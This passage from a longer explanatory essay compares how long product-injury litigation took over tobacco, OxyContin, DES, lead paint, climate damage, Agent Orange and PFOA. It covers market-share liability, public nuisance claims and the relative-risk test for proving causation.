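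By then the companies were spending more than $600 million a year on lawyers, and shareholders were nervous. They first negotiated a $368.5 billion deal that would have given them broad protection from class actions and put nicotine under federal regulation, but the deal needed an act of Congress and stalled there. Starting in July 1997, they settled with the four states closest to trial for about $40 billion. Mississippi settled less than a week before its trial, and Minnesota settled during closing arguments. In November 1998 the other 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement, under which the companies would pay $206 billion over 25 years.

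The states' legal theory remained doubtful. In 1998 Iowa's Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of that state's claims for smokers' medical costs. The companies paid because they feared losing elsewhere, and because discovery kept putting more of their secrets in the newspapers. The federal government brought a similar case in 1999, seeking some $289 billion in medical costs, and did worse than the states. A judge found that the companies had run a fraud, but an appeal court had already ruled that the racketeering law the government relied on did not allow recovery of past gains.

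The agreement opened the companies' files to the public, and the archive now holds nearly 15 million documents. The agreement set no rules for how the states spent the money. Between 2000 and 2019, they spent 2.6% of their tobacco revenue, including taxes, on preventing smoking or helping people quit. New York bought a $700,000 sprinkler system for a golf course, and North Carolina gave $42 million to tobacco farmers.

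### What smokers themselves collected

Grady Carter, a former air-traffic controller with lung cancer, won $750,000 from Brown & Williamson in 1996. The company appealed until 2001 and then paid. His was the first verdict a cigarette maker ever paid, according to the US health department's *Tobacco Litigation Case Summaries*. The states had settled in 1998, three years before that payment.

By January 2007 cigarette companies had paid judgments in only six individual cases. The best evidence on how much blame still matters comes from Florida, where a class action called *Engle* produced a $144.8 billion verdict. The state's highest court threw out the verdict in 2006 but let members of the class sue separately, without having to prove again that smoking causes certain diseases, that nicotine is addictive or that the companies hid the dangers. The Fifth Circuit had refused asbestos claimants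 this kind of shortcut in *Hardy*. By July 2019 juries had heard 258 of the Florida cases. Smokers and the companies had each won 102, and 54 had ended in mistrials.

The remaining disputes were mostly about the individual smoker, such as whether cigarettes had caused their illness and how far they were to blame. Smokers still lost as often as they won. Cases that reach a verdict are not a random sample, since the clearest ones may settle or never be filed, but the even split suggests that documents and money removed only some of the obstacles smokers faced.

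Tobacco litigation in Quebec, under a different legal system, also took decades. Two class actions began in 1998, the year of the American settlement. One covered about 90,000 people with emphysema or cancer of the lung, larynx or throat, and the other about 1.8 million addicted smokers. Together they sought more than C$27 billion. The trial opened in 2012, and the judge found against the companies in 2015. The companies lost their appeal in 2019 and sought protection from their creditors. In 2025 a court approved a plan to pay smokers and the provinces.

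The Quebec case took 27 years from filing to an approved plan, against four for the American states. The claimants won in court for sick smokers as a group, which no American class has done on that scale. But even with class action law on their side and the American documents to draw on, their case took longer than those of Borel's widow, Rose Cipollone and Mississippi combined. This is only one example, but it counts against the idea that American juries or legal costs caused all the delay.

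### OxyContin's first wave

Oxycodone, a painkiller about twice as strong as morphine, dates from 1916. In late 1995 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved OxyContin, Purdue Pharma's version, which released the drug slowly, so each pill could hold far more of it. The agency let Purdue state that slow release was "believed to reduce" the drug's appeal to abusers, though no clinical trial supported that claim. Purdue went further in a 1998 promotional video, claiming that much less than 1% of patients under a doctor's care became addicted. OxyContin sales rose from $45 million in 1996 to $1.5 billion in 2002.

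Users found that they could crush the pill and get the whole dose at once. News reports of abuse began to appear in 2000, though some evidence suggests Purdue knew about the abuse in the late 1990s. On 25 April 2001 the family of Jackie Burton, an Ohio mother of two who had died of an overdose at 28, filed the first suit. Their lawyer, Joe Hale, sat alone across from six or eight Purdue lawyers, and he dropped the case after eighteen months.

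At least 1,400 private suits followed by 2007, involving some 5,000 people. It was easy to show that opioids are addictive. The claimants failed on other points:

- **Approval:** courts were reluctant to call a drug defective when the FDA had approved it.
- **The doctor:** a drug maker's duty is to warn the prescribing doctor, not the patient. Several doctors testified that they had known the risk of addiction or that Purdue's literature had not affected their choice, so a better warning would have changed nothing.
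- **Other drugs:** many claimants had taken several painkillers, and could not show which one had caused the addiction.
- **Crime:** in some states nobody can recover for an injury that results from their own knowing part in a crime, and many claimants had forged prescriptions or misused the pills.

Purdue pressed the last point in public. In 2001 Richard Sackler, whose family owned the company, wrote of people who abused the drug: "They are the culprits and the problem. They are reckless criminals." Purdue opened one court brief by calling the claimant a convicted felon. Addicted people are likely to have done something discreditable to get more of the drug, so the addiction they sued over also gave Purdue a defence.

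Purdue copied the tobacco companies' approach to litigation costs too. It reportedly spent $400 million on OxyContin litigation between 2001 and 2006, and in December 2003 it put out a press release headed "65-0", its record in dismissed cases. But in 2007 it paid $75 million to settle with some 5,000 claimants represented by one New York firm, Simmons Hanly Conroy, and kept the terms confidential. By then the firm had put two dozen lawyers and staff and millions of dollars into the cases, and prosecutors were investigating Purdue.

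That settlement helps separate the effects of culture and cost. The claimants had the same sort of histories as those who got nothing, and they were paid once somebody could afford to fight. But $75 million among 5,000 people is $15,000 each before legal fees, for addiction or a death in the family. The cost of suing seems to explain why most claimants got nothing, and the culture of blame may explain why those who were paid got so little.

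### Governments take over again

West Virginia sued Purdue in June 2001, seven weeks after Burton's family did, and settled in 2004 for $10 million. Another 26 states and the District of Columbia settled for a combined $19.5 million in May 2007. That month Purdue also pleaded guilty to a federal felony, admitting that it had falsely marketed OxyContin as less addictive than rival drugs, and agreed to pay more than $600 million. Prosecutors estimated that this was 90% of its profit on the drug during the offence, which ended in 2001. OxyContin sales kept rising, to nearly $3 billion in 2009.

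The second wave began in 2014 with suits from local governments, including Chicago. By 2020 more than 2,700 states, counties, cities, tribes and hospitals had sued. Purdue accounted for only about 3% of opioid prescriptions between 2006 and 2012, so these claimants sued a much wider range of companies than the first claimants had, including other makers, the three distributors that handled roughly 85% of the country's drugs, and pharmacy chains such as Walgreens and CVS. Many relied on public nuisance, an old common-law claim against anyone who unreasonably interferes with a right the public shares, such as the right to a clear road or clean air.

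A special federal procedure put most of the opioid cases before one judge in Cleveland, Dan Polster, who made it clear that he wanted a settlement. Only about a tenth of the governments that could sue had done so, and a company that settled with them might still face claims from the rest. Polster approved a way to bind the governments that had not sued to a settlement, but an appeals court struck it down in 2020. Tobacco companies had not faced this problem because the states had mostly represented their cities.

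Oklahoma took the first state case to trial and in 2019 won a judgment of $465 million against Johnson & Johnson. The state's highest court reversed it in 2021, holding that public nuisance did not cover the sale of a lawful product. Before that ruling, in July 2021, Johnson & Johnson and the three distributors had offered up to $26 billion in a national agreement that took effect in 2022. Other makers and the pharmacy chains followed. Pattani (2026), in *Dubious Buys Raise Alarm Over Local Control of Opioid Cash*, puts the expected total at about $60 billion over nearly two decades. The lawyers had learned from tobacco to include some rules on spending, but the rules are loose, and she found that one West Virginia county had spent $36,200 of its share on a pickleball court. Some companies are still settling. In October 2026, CVS agreed to pay $315 million to end a federal case from 2024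 (PBS News, *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle Justice Department case*, 2026).

Purdue took longest. It filed for bankruptcy in September 2019, which halted the suits against it much as Manville's filing had. The Supreme Court blocked its first plan in 2024 because the plan gave the Sacklers, who were not bankrupt themselves, immunity from lawsuits, according to My Central Oregon's *Hearings begin to finalize Purdue Pharma $7.4 billion bankruptcy settlement plan* (2025). A judge approved a new plan, worth $7.4 billion and without full immunity, in November 2025. It took effect on 1 May 2026, and payments will run for 15 years. Purdue has now dissolved, and a new company, Knoa Pharma, is to devote its resources to repairing the damage, according to NTD's *Purdue Pharma Dissolves in Bankruptcy, Names Board of Nonprofit Successor*.

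Governments get most of that money. Lawyers expected individuals who could prove a prescription for a Purdue opioid to receive about $8,000 to $16,000 before legal fees, according to the news summary *Judge approves Purdue opioid settlement*. Some objectors told the judge that only the victims should be paid. When a government sues for its own costs, it avoids the argument about blame, but the people who were injured are no longer part of the case.

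### Why opioids took half as long

Tobacco litigation took 44 years to get from the first lawsuit to a general settlement, about twice as long as the 21 years for opioids. The ratio is similar if we start counting when the facts were beyond serious dispute. Tobacco took 34 years from the Surgeon General's report, and opioids took 15 years from Purdue's guilty plea.

Public claimants can't fully explain this. States began suing Purdue within weeks of the first private suit, but for more than a decade they settled for amounts that Purdue could earn in days. A company can't blame a state for taking the drug, as it can blame an individual user, but the state still needs evidence and the money to use it in court.

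Experienced lawyers probably mattered more. Fees from asbestos cases had paid for the tobacco cases, and several tobacco lawyers, including Mike Moore, went on to lead the opioid ones. They had a working model since 1998, but it is less clear why nobody applied it in full until 2014. Perhaps the death toll had to grow before thousands of counties would join.

The biggest difference between the tobacco and opioid cases may have been how soon the evidence came out. Smokers' lawyers waited 39 years after the first suit for the internal papers that turned opinion against the companies. In the opioid cases the wait was six years, because federal prosecutors spent that time going through millions of Purdue's records and got a guilty plea at the end. Simmons Hanly Conroy's lawyers also obtained millions of pages for their private claimants, but those cases settled on confidential terms. Much of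 the evidence stayed hidden even after the plea. When Kentucky settled for $24 million in 2015, Purdue made the state destroy its copies.

Opioid claimants also had a simpler harm to prove. An overdose kills within hours, while a lung tumour can take decades to develop, so claimants didn't need new science to show that opioids cause deaths.

Many people died during those twenty-one years. Opioid overdoses killed nearly 450,000 Americans between 1999 and 2018 and about 50,000 more in 2019. Purdue did not cause all of those deaths, and neither did the industry as a whole. After 2010 doctors prescribed less, and many addicted people moved to heroin and then to illegal fentanyl, which by 2016 was the leading cause of overdose deaths. But about four in five heroin users had started on prescription pills. The 2022 settlement came after that shift, when cutting the supply of pills could do much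 less, while a settlement of that size in 2007 would have come before most of it.

Tobacco has killed far more people, more than 20 million Americans in half a century by Engstrom and Rabin's estimate. If those deaths were spread evenly, which is only a rough assumption, about 13 or 14 million occurred between the Surgeon General's report and the 1998 settlement. Smoking rates fell from 42% of adults in 1965 to 21% in 2005, but Rabin mostly credits health information, smoking bans and taxes, and counts litigation among the less successful measures. Whether lawsuits helped bring about some of those measures is a separate question.

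| Date | Tobacco | Opioids (OxyContin) |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | Before 1900 | 1996 |
| First credible warning | 1928, one American study; 1950, the studies that raised the alarm | 2000 in news reports; Purdue may have known in the late 1990s |
| Scientific consensus | 1964 | Long before 1996 for opioids in general; 2007 for OxyContin's false marketing, when Purdue pleaded guilty |
| First suit | 1954 | 2001 |
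| First lasting win | 2001 (*Carter*, on a 1996 verdict) | None by an individual against Purdue before it dissolved in 2026 |
| General settlement | 1998 in the United States; 2025 in Quebec | 2022; Purdue's own plan 2026 |
| Main regulatory act or withdrawal | Packet warnings 1966; federal regulation of the industry 2009 | Harder-to-crush pill 2010; federal prescribing guideline 2016; Purdue stops promoting opioids 2018 |
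| Legal lag | 73 years from the 1928 warning, or 51 from 1950; 37 years from consensus | No win yet after 26 years |

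## What happened when no one could say whose product did the harm?

A claimant must ordinarily show that the defendant's product injured her. Clarence Borel could list the brands of insulation he had handled, but a woman whose mother took a pill in 1950 usually could not name its maker, even if she could prove that the drug had given her cancer. If five firms each made a fifth of the pills, each can truthfully say that the pill probably came from another firm, so none is held liable even though one of them made it.

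### DES and the rule on market shares

Diethylstilbestrol, or DES, is a synthetic form of the hormone oestrogen. In 1947 the FDA allowed companies to sell it for preventing miscarriage, as an experimental use. In 1952 the agency decided that DES was no longer a new drug, so any firm could make it without applying. About 200 firms eventually made it. In 1953 a trial in Chicago found that DES did not prevent miscarriage, but doctors went on prescribing it, and between 1.5 and 3 million pregnant women took it.

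In 1971 the Boston gynaecologist Arthur Herbst and two colleagues reported on eight young women with a vaginal cancer that doctors almost never saw in women so young. They compared each patient with four women born at about the same time in the same hospital. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES early in pregnancy, and none of the 32 other mothers had. The FDA acted against the use of DES in pregnancy later that year.

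The science took months once someone looked, but finding the maker was much harder. Every firm used the same formula, doctors tended to prescribe the drug by its generic name, and pharmacists handed out whatever brand they had. The cancer took at least ten or twelve years to appear, and by then few families or pharmacies had records. By 1980 the companies had won all but two of the decided cases, because the daughters could not identify the manufacturer.

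Judith Sindell had a tumour removed and needed regular checks for more. A court dismissed her suit because she could not say whose product had harmed her, but the Supreme Court of California revived it by four votes to three in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). The judges first considered three existing theories of liability and found that none fitted.

Sindell's lawyers relied mainly on a 1948 case in which two hunters fired carelessly towards a third man and a shot hit his eye. Nobody could tell whose shot it was, so the court made each hunter liable unless he could clear himself. But both hunters were in court, whereas Sindell's appeal involved five companies out of about 200, and the responsible one might not be among them. She also argued that the makers had acted together. The judges replied that the companies had only copied one another's tests and marketing, as firms in most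 industries do. She also cited a federal case in which a judge had been willing to hold almost the whole American blasting-cap industry responsible for injuries to 13 children. That industry had six makers and had left some of its safety work to a trade association. DES had far more makers, and the FDA largely set their standards.

The court therefore made a new rule. A claimant must sue the makers of a "substantial share" of the DES her mother might have taken. Each maker then pays a share of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless it proves that it could not have made the pills her mother took. One company had already left Sindell's case by showing that it made no DES until after she was born.

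Suppose three firms made all of a drug, with 50%, 30% and 20% of sales, and it causes a woman a $1 million injury. She sues the two largest, which owe her damages in proportion to their sales, $500,000 and $300,000. She can't recover the other $200,000 unless she also sues the smallest firm. If a hundred women with the same injury sue all three firms, the largest pays each of them $500,000, or $50 million in all. On average its pills injured fifty of the women, so it would have paid the same if every woman had known whose pills she took. Each firm's total bill matches the harm it did, which gives it a reason to test its drug.

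Justice Richardson, dissenting, objected that a company could have to pay although it very probably had nothing to do with the claimant's injury. He is right about the single case. In the example, the smallest firm pays $200,000 to a woman even though there is an 80% chance that it never supplied her mother. The majority's answer depends on having many claimants, so that overpayments to some cancel underpayments to others. It also depends on knowing the market shares, and the judges admitted that exact figures were probably impossible to get after so many years. Richardson also complained that nobody could tell what "substantial" meant. In a later case, the Supreme Court of California held that 10% of national sales was not enough.

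*Sindell* only allowed the case to go ahead. The first DES daughter to win and keep a verdict seems to have been Joyce Bichler, in New York. In 1979 a jury found that Eli Lilly, the largest maker, should have tested the drug on pregnant mice, and awarded her $500,000 on the theory that the makers had acted together. The California judges rejected that theory a year later. New York's highest court upheld the award in 1982, largely because Lilly's lawyers had not objected to the theory at trial.

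### Why the rule stayed rare

The US Supreme Court declined to review *Sindell*, which left each state to choose. Washington and Wisconsin adopted versions of the rule in 1984, New York in 1989 and Florida in 1990. Michigan chose a narrower version in which the claimant had to sue every maker she could. Missouri rejected the rule in 1984, Iowa in 1986, Illinois in 1990, Rhode Island in 1991 and Ohio in 1998. The Iowa judges thought making firms pay without proof of causation was a job for the legislature, and the Illinois judges doubted that anyone could reconstruct the market shares.

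New York's courts went furthest. They based each maker's share on national sales and held a maker liable even if it proved that it had not made the mother's pills. Otherwise, firms would pay only a market share when they probably had not made the pills and nothing when they could prove it, so their total payments would be less than the harm they caused. New York's legislature had also given DES daughters a year, starting in 1986, to bring claims that were already out of time. Without that year, many of them could not have used the new rule.

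The rule requires every maker's product to be equally dangerous, so it has rarely succeeded outside DES cases. Most courts refused to apply it to asbestos because one firm's pipe covering could shed much more dust than another's, and could contain a different type of fibre, so sales were a poor guide to harm. Hawaii accepted the rule in 1991 for a blood-clotting product that had infected patients with HIV. New Hampshire used it against Exxon over MTBE, a petrol additive that had got into groundwater. Petrol from different refineries mixes in pipelines and tanks, so nobody could trace the additive in a well to one company, but there were good sales figures. In 2015 the state's highest court upheld a $236 million verdict.

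### England chooses full payment

English judges faced a similar problem when workers who had breathed asbestos in several employers' workplaces developed mesothelioma. The argument in *Borel* that every exposure adds to the injury applies to asbestosis but not to mesothelioma. A few fibres might be enough to start the tumour, and later exposure might make no difference. A worker exposed by two careless employers therefore could not show that either had probably caused his disease. In 2001 the Court of Appeal held that such claimants must lose.

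The House of Lords, then the highest court, reversed that decision in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). It held that a careless employer is liable if it materially increased the risk of the disease, but did not settle how much each employer should pay. In *Barker v Corus*, on 3 May 2006, the Lords limited each employer's share to the proportion of the risk it had created, much as in *Sindell*.

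The difference matters when some of the firms have disappeared, which is common with a disease this slow to appear. Suppose that, instead of the three drug makers, three employers were responsible for 50%, 30% and 20% of the risk, and the first has gone bankrupt and left no insurer. Under *Barker* the widow collects $500,000 of her $1 million. If each employer is liable for the whole, she collects all of it from the other two, and they cover the bankrupt firm's share.

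Unions and many MPs protested. Parliament was already debating a compensation bill, and the government added a clause making each responsible employer liable for the full amount in mesothelioma cases, including past ones. The Compensation Act became law on 25 July 2006, twelve weeks after the ruling. In 2014 Parliament set up an insurer-funded scheme to compensate people who could find neither an employer nor an insurer to sue.

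Parliament took twelve weeks, far less time than any judge took to change a rule for asbestos workers. It helped that the Lords had already done the difficult legal work, a bill was at hand, and the victims were well organised and had a disease with one known cause. Parliament also confined the clause to mesothelioma, so workers with lung cancer gained nothing from it.

### Lead paint

White lead was a common pigment in house paint, and children swallow it in flakes and dust. In 1900 Sherwin-Williams, a large American paint company, told its staff that white lead was a "deadly cumulative poison". In 1904 an Australian doctor, Lockhart Gibson, traced the poisoning of children in Queensland to paint on their homes. France and several other countries restricted the pigment in the early twentieth century. American makers kept advertising it for interiors for decades, and the United States did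 not ban consumer lead paint until 1978.

Children poisoned by lead paint had even more trouble than DES plaintiffs in identifying whose product had harmed them. An old house might have ten coats of paint applied over ten decades, and the pigment in each coat might have come from any of several firms. A child in Massachusetts sued the pigment makers in 1987 and lost because she could not show which of them had supplied the lead. In 1997, Pennsylvania's highest court rejected market-share liability for lead because makers had entered and left the market during the house's more than 100 years, and their pigments differed in how readily the body absorbed the lead.

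Wisconsin was the exception. In 2005 its highest court extended the state's DES rule to lead pigment, but the boy who won that ruling lost his trial two years later. The legislature narrowed the rule in 2011. Three other claimants won $2 million each in 2019, and a federal appeals court overturned the verdicts in 2021. No child appears to have collected on a contested judgment against a pigment maker.

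Governments then tried public nuisance claims, as they later did against opioid companies. Rhode Island sued makers of lead pigment in 1999. The first trial ended with a hung jury, but in 2006 a second jury found three companies liable for a clean-up that the state estimated would cost about $2.4 billion. The state's highest court overturned the verdict in 2008. It held that a defendant must control the thing causing the nuisance at the time of the harm, and the companies had given up control when they sold the pigment. Courts in New Jersey, Missouri and Illinois also rejected such claims.

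A group of California cities and counties had sued in 2000 on the same theory. The trial judge awarded them $1.15 billion in a judgment completed in early 2014. In 2017 an appeal court upheld liability but limited the clean-up to houses built before 1951, because there was too little evidence that the companies had promoted interior lead paint after that. The trial court then cut the sum to $409 million. In July 2019 ConAgra, NL Industries and Sherwin-Williams settled for $305 million, nineteen years after the suit began.

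The claim succeeded in California because it concerned a different harm. A sick child has to trace the lead in her blood to one firm's pigment, whereas the counties had to show that lead paint was widespread in their housing and that each company's advertising had been a substantial factor in putting it there, without identifying whose paint was on which wall. The judges also held that a company could be liable for helping to create the hazard even if it no longer controlled it. But selling a lawful product was not enough for liability. The counties had to prove that each company had promoted the paint for homes while knowing that it poisoned children.

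Rhode Island's judges reasonably worried that if the pigment makers paid, landlords would have less reason to maintain their houses. Old lead paint is most dangerous when it peels, and landlords control whether it peels. That is a reason to divide the cost between landlords and makers, but Rhode Island's rule left the makers with none of it. The California money went to removing hazards from buildings, and children whom the paint had already poisoned got nothing from it.

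### Climate damage

Carbon dioxide from a Texas power station spreads through the whole atmosphere within a year or two, so every emitter adds a very small amount to every heatwave and flood. In the DES cases, by contrast, one unknown firm did all the harm to each woman. Sharing out the climate damage among producers is possible in principle. The researcher Richard Heede calculated in 2014 that 90 producers of fossil fuel and cement accounted for 63% of industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions since the eighteenth century. But each producer's share is small, and customers burned most of the fuel.

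A German court has come closest to holding an emitter liable in proportion to its emissions. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer whose town lies below a melting glacier, sued the energy company RWE in 2015 for 0.47% of the cost of flood protection, matching the company's estimated share of historical industrial emissions. In 2025 the appeal court in Hamm accepted that a large emitter could in principle owe such a sum, but dismissed his claim because the risk to his own house was too low.

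In the United States, the argument has so far been about whether state courts may hear climate cases. Some states sued power companies in 2004 to force cuts in emissions, but in 2011 the US Supreme Court blocked such suits under federal law. Claims Journal's *Facing Climate Lawsuits, Big Oil Again Turns to Supreme Court* (2026) recounts how governments then turned to state law. ExxonMobil and Suncor, a Canadian oil company, say nearly 60 state and local governments now have similar suits, but none has reached trial.

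The City and County of Boulder, in Colorado, sued those two companies in April 2018 for public nuisance, trespass, deception of consumers and other wrongs, seeking money for the cost of fires, floods and heat. The parties spent the next five years disputing whether the case belonged in federal or state court. Colorado's highest court let the case go ahead in May 2025, by five votes to two, and the companies appealed. According to the law blog Legal Planet, the case has not yet reached discovery.

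The US Supreme Court heard *Suncor Energy, Inc. v. Commissioners of Boulder County* on 5 October 2026. According to the Court's official statement of the questions, the issues are whether federal law rules out state-law claims over the effects of global greenhouse-gas emissions, and whether the Court has jurisdiction yet, since it normally reviews only final state-court judgments.

The companies, with the Trump administration's support, argue that a state cannot use its own law against conduct across the country and the world, and that the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, displaces such claims anyway. Saikrishna Prakash, a law professor who supports the companies, warns that if they lose, Boulder could hold thousands of other firms liable. Boulder's lawyer told the justices that the case was about deception, which resembles the argument that succeeded over lead paint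 in California, where liability depended on what the paint companies had known and advertised.

Legal Planet presents the UCLA professor Alejandro Camacho's argument against the companies. He points out that the Clean Air Act contains clauses that preserve state remedies, and that in an earlier case the court let a state jury punish a nuclear company even though federal rules governed nuclear safety. He also argues that a damages award does not set a standard for anyone outside the case. That last point is weaker if nearly 60 governments can each win damages, because a company facing that many awards would have to treat them much like a rule.

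Drugmand (2026) reports in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* that several justices doubted the constitutional argument. Elena Kagan asked what text or precedent supported it, and John Roberts noted that people often sue at home over conduct elsewhere. But Brett Kavanaugh saw a "wall of precedents" against state claims over pollution that crosses borders. Samuel Alito, who owns oil shares, has withdrawn, so eight justices will decide the case. A four-four tie would leave the Colorado ruling in place.

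The court had not ruled by late October, and a decision is expected by mid-2027, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court grants certiorari in Boulder climate case*. The court could send the case back for lack of jurisdiction, or leave Boulder with only its deception claims. A broad win for the companies would end several dozen suits, and Camacho thinks the court's reasoning might also apply to other harms that cross borders.

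### The dates

Workers with mesothelioma who had only one employer did not face the problem in *Fairchild*, so the last column covers only those with several.

| Date | DES | Lead paint | Climate damage | Mesothelioma, several employers (England) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sale | 1940s | Before 1900 | Before 1900 | Before 1900 |
| First credible warning | 1971 | 1904 in Australia; 1914 in the United States | 1965, US President's science advisers | 1960 |
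| Scientific consensus | 1971 | By the 1940s, for children who ate paint | 1990s | 1964 |
| First suit | About 1974 | 1987 | 2004 | Late 1990s (*Fairchild*) |
| First lasting win | 1982 (*Bichler*) | 2017 (California counties) | None | 2002 (*Fairchild*) |
| General settlement | None in the United States; a Dutch fund in 2006 | 2019, California only | None | None; payment scheme 2014 |
| Main regulatory act or withdrawal | 1971 | US ban 1978 | No US limit on total emissions | British ban 1999 |
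| Legal lag | 11 years | 113 years from the first warning, or 103 from the first American one; about 75 from consensus | No win yet after 61 years | 42 years; 38 from consensus |

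## What happened when no one could say which illnesses a product had caused?

DES caused a cancer that young women otherwise almost never get, so the daughters knew the drug had made them ill but not which company had made it. Most harmful products cause illnesses that people also get without them. Such a product raises the total number of cases, as a higher speed limit raises the number of road deaths, but no doctor can say which patients it made ill. Lawyers call this the problem of the indeterminate plaintiff.

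### From a raised rate to one patient

Relative risk, or RR, is the number of times more common a disease is among people exposed to something than among people who were not. Suppose 100 people in every 100,000 get a certain cancer anyway, and 130 in every 100,000 get it if they live near a chemical factory. The relative risk is 1.3. Thirty of the 130 patients are extra, so the chance that the factory caused the illness of a patient picked at random is 30 out of 130, or 23%. In general:

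probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

In most civil cases the claimant must show that her account is more than 50% likely to be true. The estimated probability that a product caused her illness passes 50% when the relative risk passes 2, so some courts ask whether the product at least doubled the risk. In 1982 a federal judge in California applied this test to people who had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysing nerve disease, after the swine flu vaccinations of 1976. The lawyer Schachtman collects this ruling and many others in *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation*.

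The table shows what the test does to a firm if each illness is worth $100,000.

| | Cases rise from 100 to 130 | Cases rise from 100 to 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Illnesses the product caused | 30 | 150 |
| Probability of causation | 23% | 60% |
| Harm done | $3 million | $15 million |
| Firm pays if "more likely than not" decides | Nothing | $25 million |
| Firm pays each patient in proportion | $3 million | $15 million |

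All 130 patients in the first column lose, though the product harmed 30 of them, and all 250 in the second win, though it harmed only 150. The last row shows proportional liability, under which each patient receives her loss multiplied by the probability that the product caused her illness. In the first column, each patient receives about $23,000, for a total of $3 million, which equals the harm the product caused. *Sindell* divided damages among possible makers in the same way.

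Economists disagree about whether courts should award damages all-or-nothing or in proportion to the probability that the firm caused the harm, mostly because they have different goals. *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar 1997) describes both sides. One side wants to minimize courts' average error in individual cases. If there is a 40% chance that a firm caused a $100 loss, a court that awards nothing is wrong by $40 on average. A court that awards $40 is wrong by $60 when the firm caused the loss and by $40 when it did not, which averages $48. The other side is concerned with how much care firms take. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the maker of a product that always raises the rate of a disease by 30% would never pay damages, however many people the product injured.

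For controlling risk, the second camp seems right. But proportional payment underpays everyone the product harmed, and when the relative risk is below 2, most of the money goes to people whose illness had another cause. Such a system would also be expensive to run, since anyone with the disease could sue anyone who might have contributed to it.

### Trouble with the doubling test

Smoking easily passes the test. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2011), written for American judges, puts the relative risk of lung cancer at about 10, which implies a probability of about 90% that smoking caused a given smoker's lung cancer. South Korea's Supreme Court nevertheless rejected smokers' claims, reasoning that lung cancer has many causes and that a higher rate of disease in a group cannot prove what caused one person's illness. The philosopher Broadbent (2015), in *Epidemiological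 evidence in law*, replies that this confuses proving that something is certain with proving that it is probable.

Broadbent also warns that the formula gives only a minimum. Suppose 100 people would all have developed a cancer at 70, and a chemical brings it on at 60. By the age of 80, all 100 have had the cancer, as have all 100 people in a matching unexposed group. The relative risk is 1 and the formula gives a probability of zero, although the chemical made every one of the exposed people ill ten years earlier. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* makes the same point with a cohort of two exposed people and their unexposed twins. So a relative risk of 1.5 shows that the probability is at least a third, and a court that throws the case out has treated it as exactly a third. The epidemiologist Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*,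 complained that expert witnesses made this mistake so often that it had entered precedents and legislation.

Averages also hide differences between workers. A workforce with a relative risk of 1.3 may include one worker in ten whose risk has tripled, while the rest are hardly affected. If one of those high-risk workers falls ill, the probability that the exposure caused it is 67%, but the published average implies only 23%. Studies also have margins of error, so two studies of the same population might easily report relative risks of 1.9 and 2.1. A patient would collect full damages based on the second study but nothing based on the first.

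Schachtman defends the test. He accepts that the objections could be true in a given case, but says the claimant must show that they are. He adds that researchers can study the heavily exposed group separately and apply the same arithmetic to it. This is a good answer when somebody has the data, but forty sick workers from one plant are usually too few for such a study, and the company may hold the exposure records.

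Neither rule works well when causes multiply each other's effects. In an example of Ben-Shahar's, a product alone gives 1% of its users a disease, smoking alone gives it to 4% of smokers, and the two together give it to 15%. Under the formula, there is a 73% chance that the product caused a smoker's illness, because it raised his risk from 4% to 15%, and a 93% chance that smoking did. Both figures are above 50%, and they add up to far more than 100%. One proposal gives each cause its own risk plus half of the extra 10 points that arise when the two combine, so the product gets 6 of the 15 points and smoking gets 9. Critics replied that the half is arbitrary. Researchers are still working on this problem, and *Individual causal attribution in occupational disease claims* recommends statistical methods for dividing the cause of one worker's illness between his job and everything else.

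### Agent Orange: a little for everyone

Between 1962 and 1971 the US military sprayed nearly 20 million gallons of herbicide over Vietnam to strip forests and destroy crops. More than half of it was Agent Orange, a mixture contaminated with dioxin, which is extremely poisonous to laboratory animals. In 1969 researchers reported that one of Agent Orange's two ingredients caused birth defects in mice, and the military stopped using the mixture the next year.

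Paul Reutershan, a helicopter crew chief with abdominal cancer, sued in 1978. A class action for veterans and their families followed against seven chemical companies. The veterans blamed Agent Orange for cancers, nerve damage, birth defects in their children, and chloracne, a skin disease typical of exposure to dioxin, a contaminant in the herbicide. Except for chloracne, all of these also occur in people who were never exposed to Agent Orange. Few veterans knew how much of it they had been exposed to.

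Jack Weinstein, a federal judge in Brooklyn, took over the case in 1983, set a trial date and pressed both sides to settle. They agreed on $180 million hours before the trial was due to start on 7 May 1984. Weinstein thought the evidence of causation was very weak. When he approved the settlement, he gave an example like the one above, in which 1,000 expected cancers rose to 1,100, and suggested that a class action could let all 1,100 patients share what the makers owed for the extra hundred. But nobody had a figure for the real increase. In 1985 he dismissed the claims of veterans who had left the class to sue alone, because their experts could not show that Agent Orange had caused their illnesses.

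The settlement money went to totally disabled veterans and to the families of those who had died, whatever disease they had. About 52,000 people received an average of roughly $3,800. That was tiny compensation for the veterans' illnesses, but it may have been generous given the evidence in 1984, ten years before a National Academy of Sciences committee found sufficient evidence linking the herbicides to three cancers.

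Congress passed a law in 1991 that spares Vietnam veterans from having to prove what caused their illnesses. The government presumes that certain diseases in these veterans result from their service and pays disability benefits for them. The list now includes type 2 diabetes, which millions of Americans have for other reasons. Taxpayers can choose to pay for some illnesses that service did not cause, but a court would find it hard to make a company overpay in this way.

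### PFAS: seven years to find out

PFAS are a family of thousands of very durable industrial chemicals. DuPont began using one of them, PFOA (also called C8), to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia in 1951. The company's toxicologists warned in 1961 that PFOA enlarged rats' livers. In 1984 DuPont found the chemical in local tap water but did not tell residents or regulators.

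Wilbur Tennant, a farmer, lost more than a hundred cattle beside a creek that ran from a DuPont landfill. His lawyer, Rob Bilott, sued in 1999 and obtained the company's internal papers, and DuPont settled in 2001. The cattle had one obvious source of poison, but it was harder to tell whether the chemical PFOA had harmed the tens of thousands of people who drank it in their water, because their illnesses were ordinary and almost nobody had published research on what PFOA does to humans.

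Bilott filed *Leach v. DuPont* for the residents in 2001. Instead of arguing about missing science, the two sides agreed in a settlement, which the court approved in 2005, to create it:

1. Lawyers for the residents and for DuPont jointly chose three epidemiologists, who became the C8 Science Panel.
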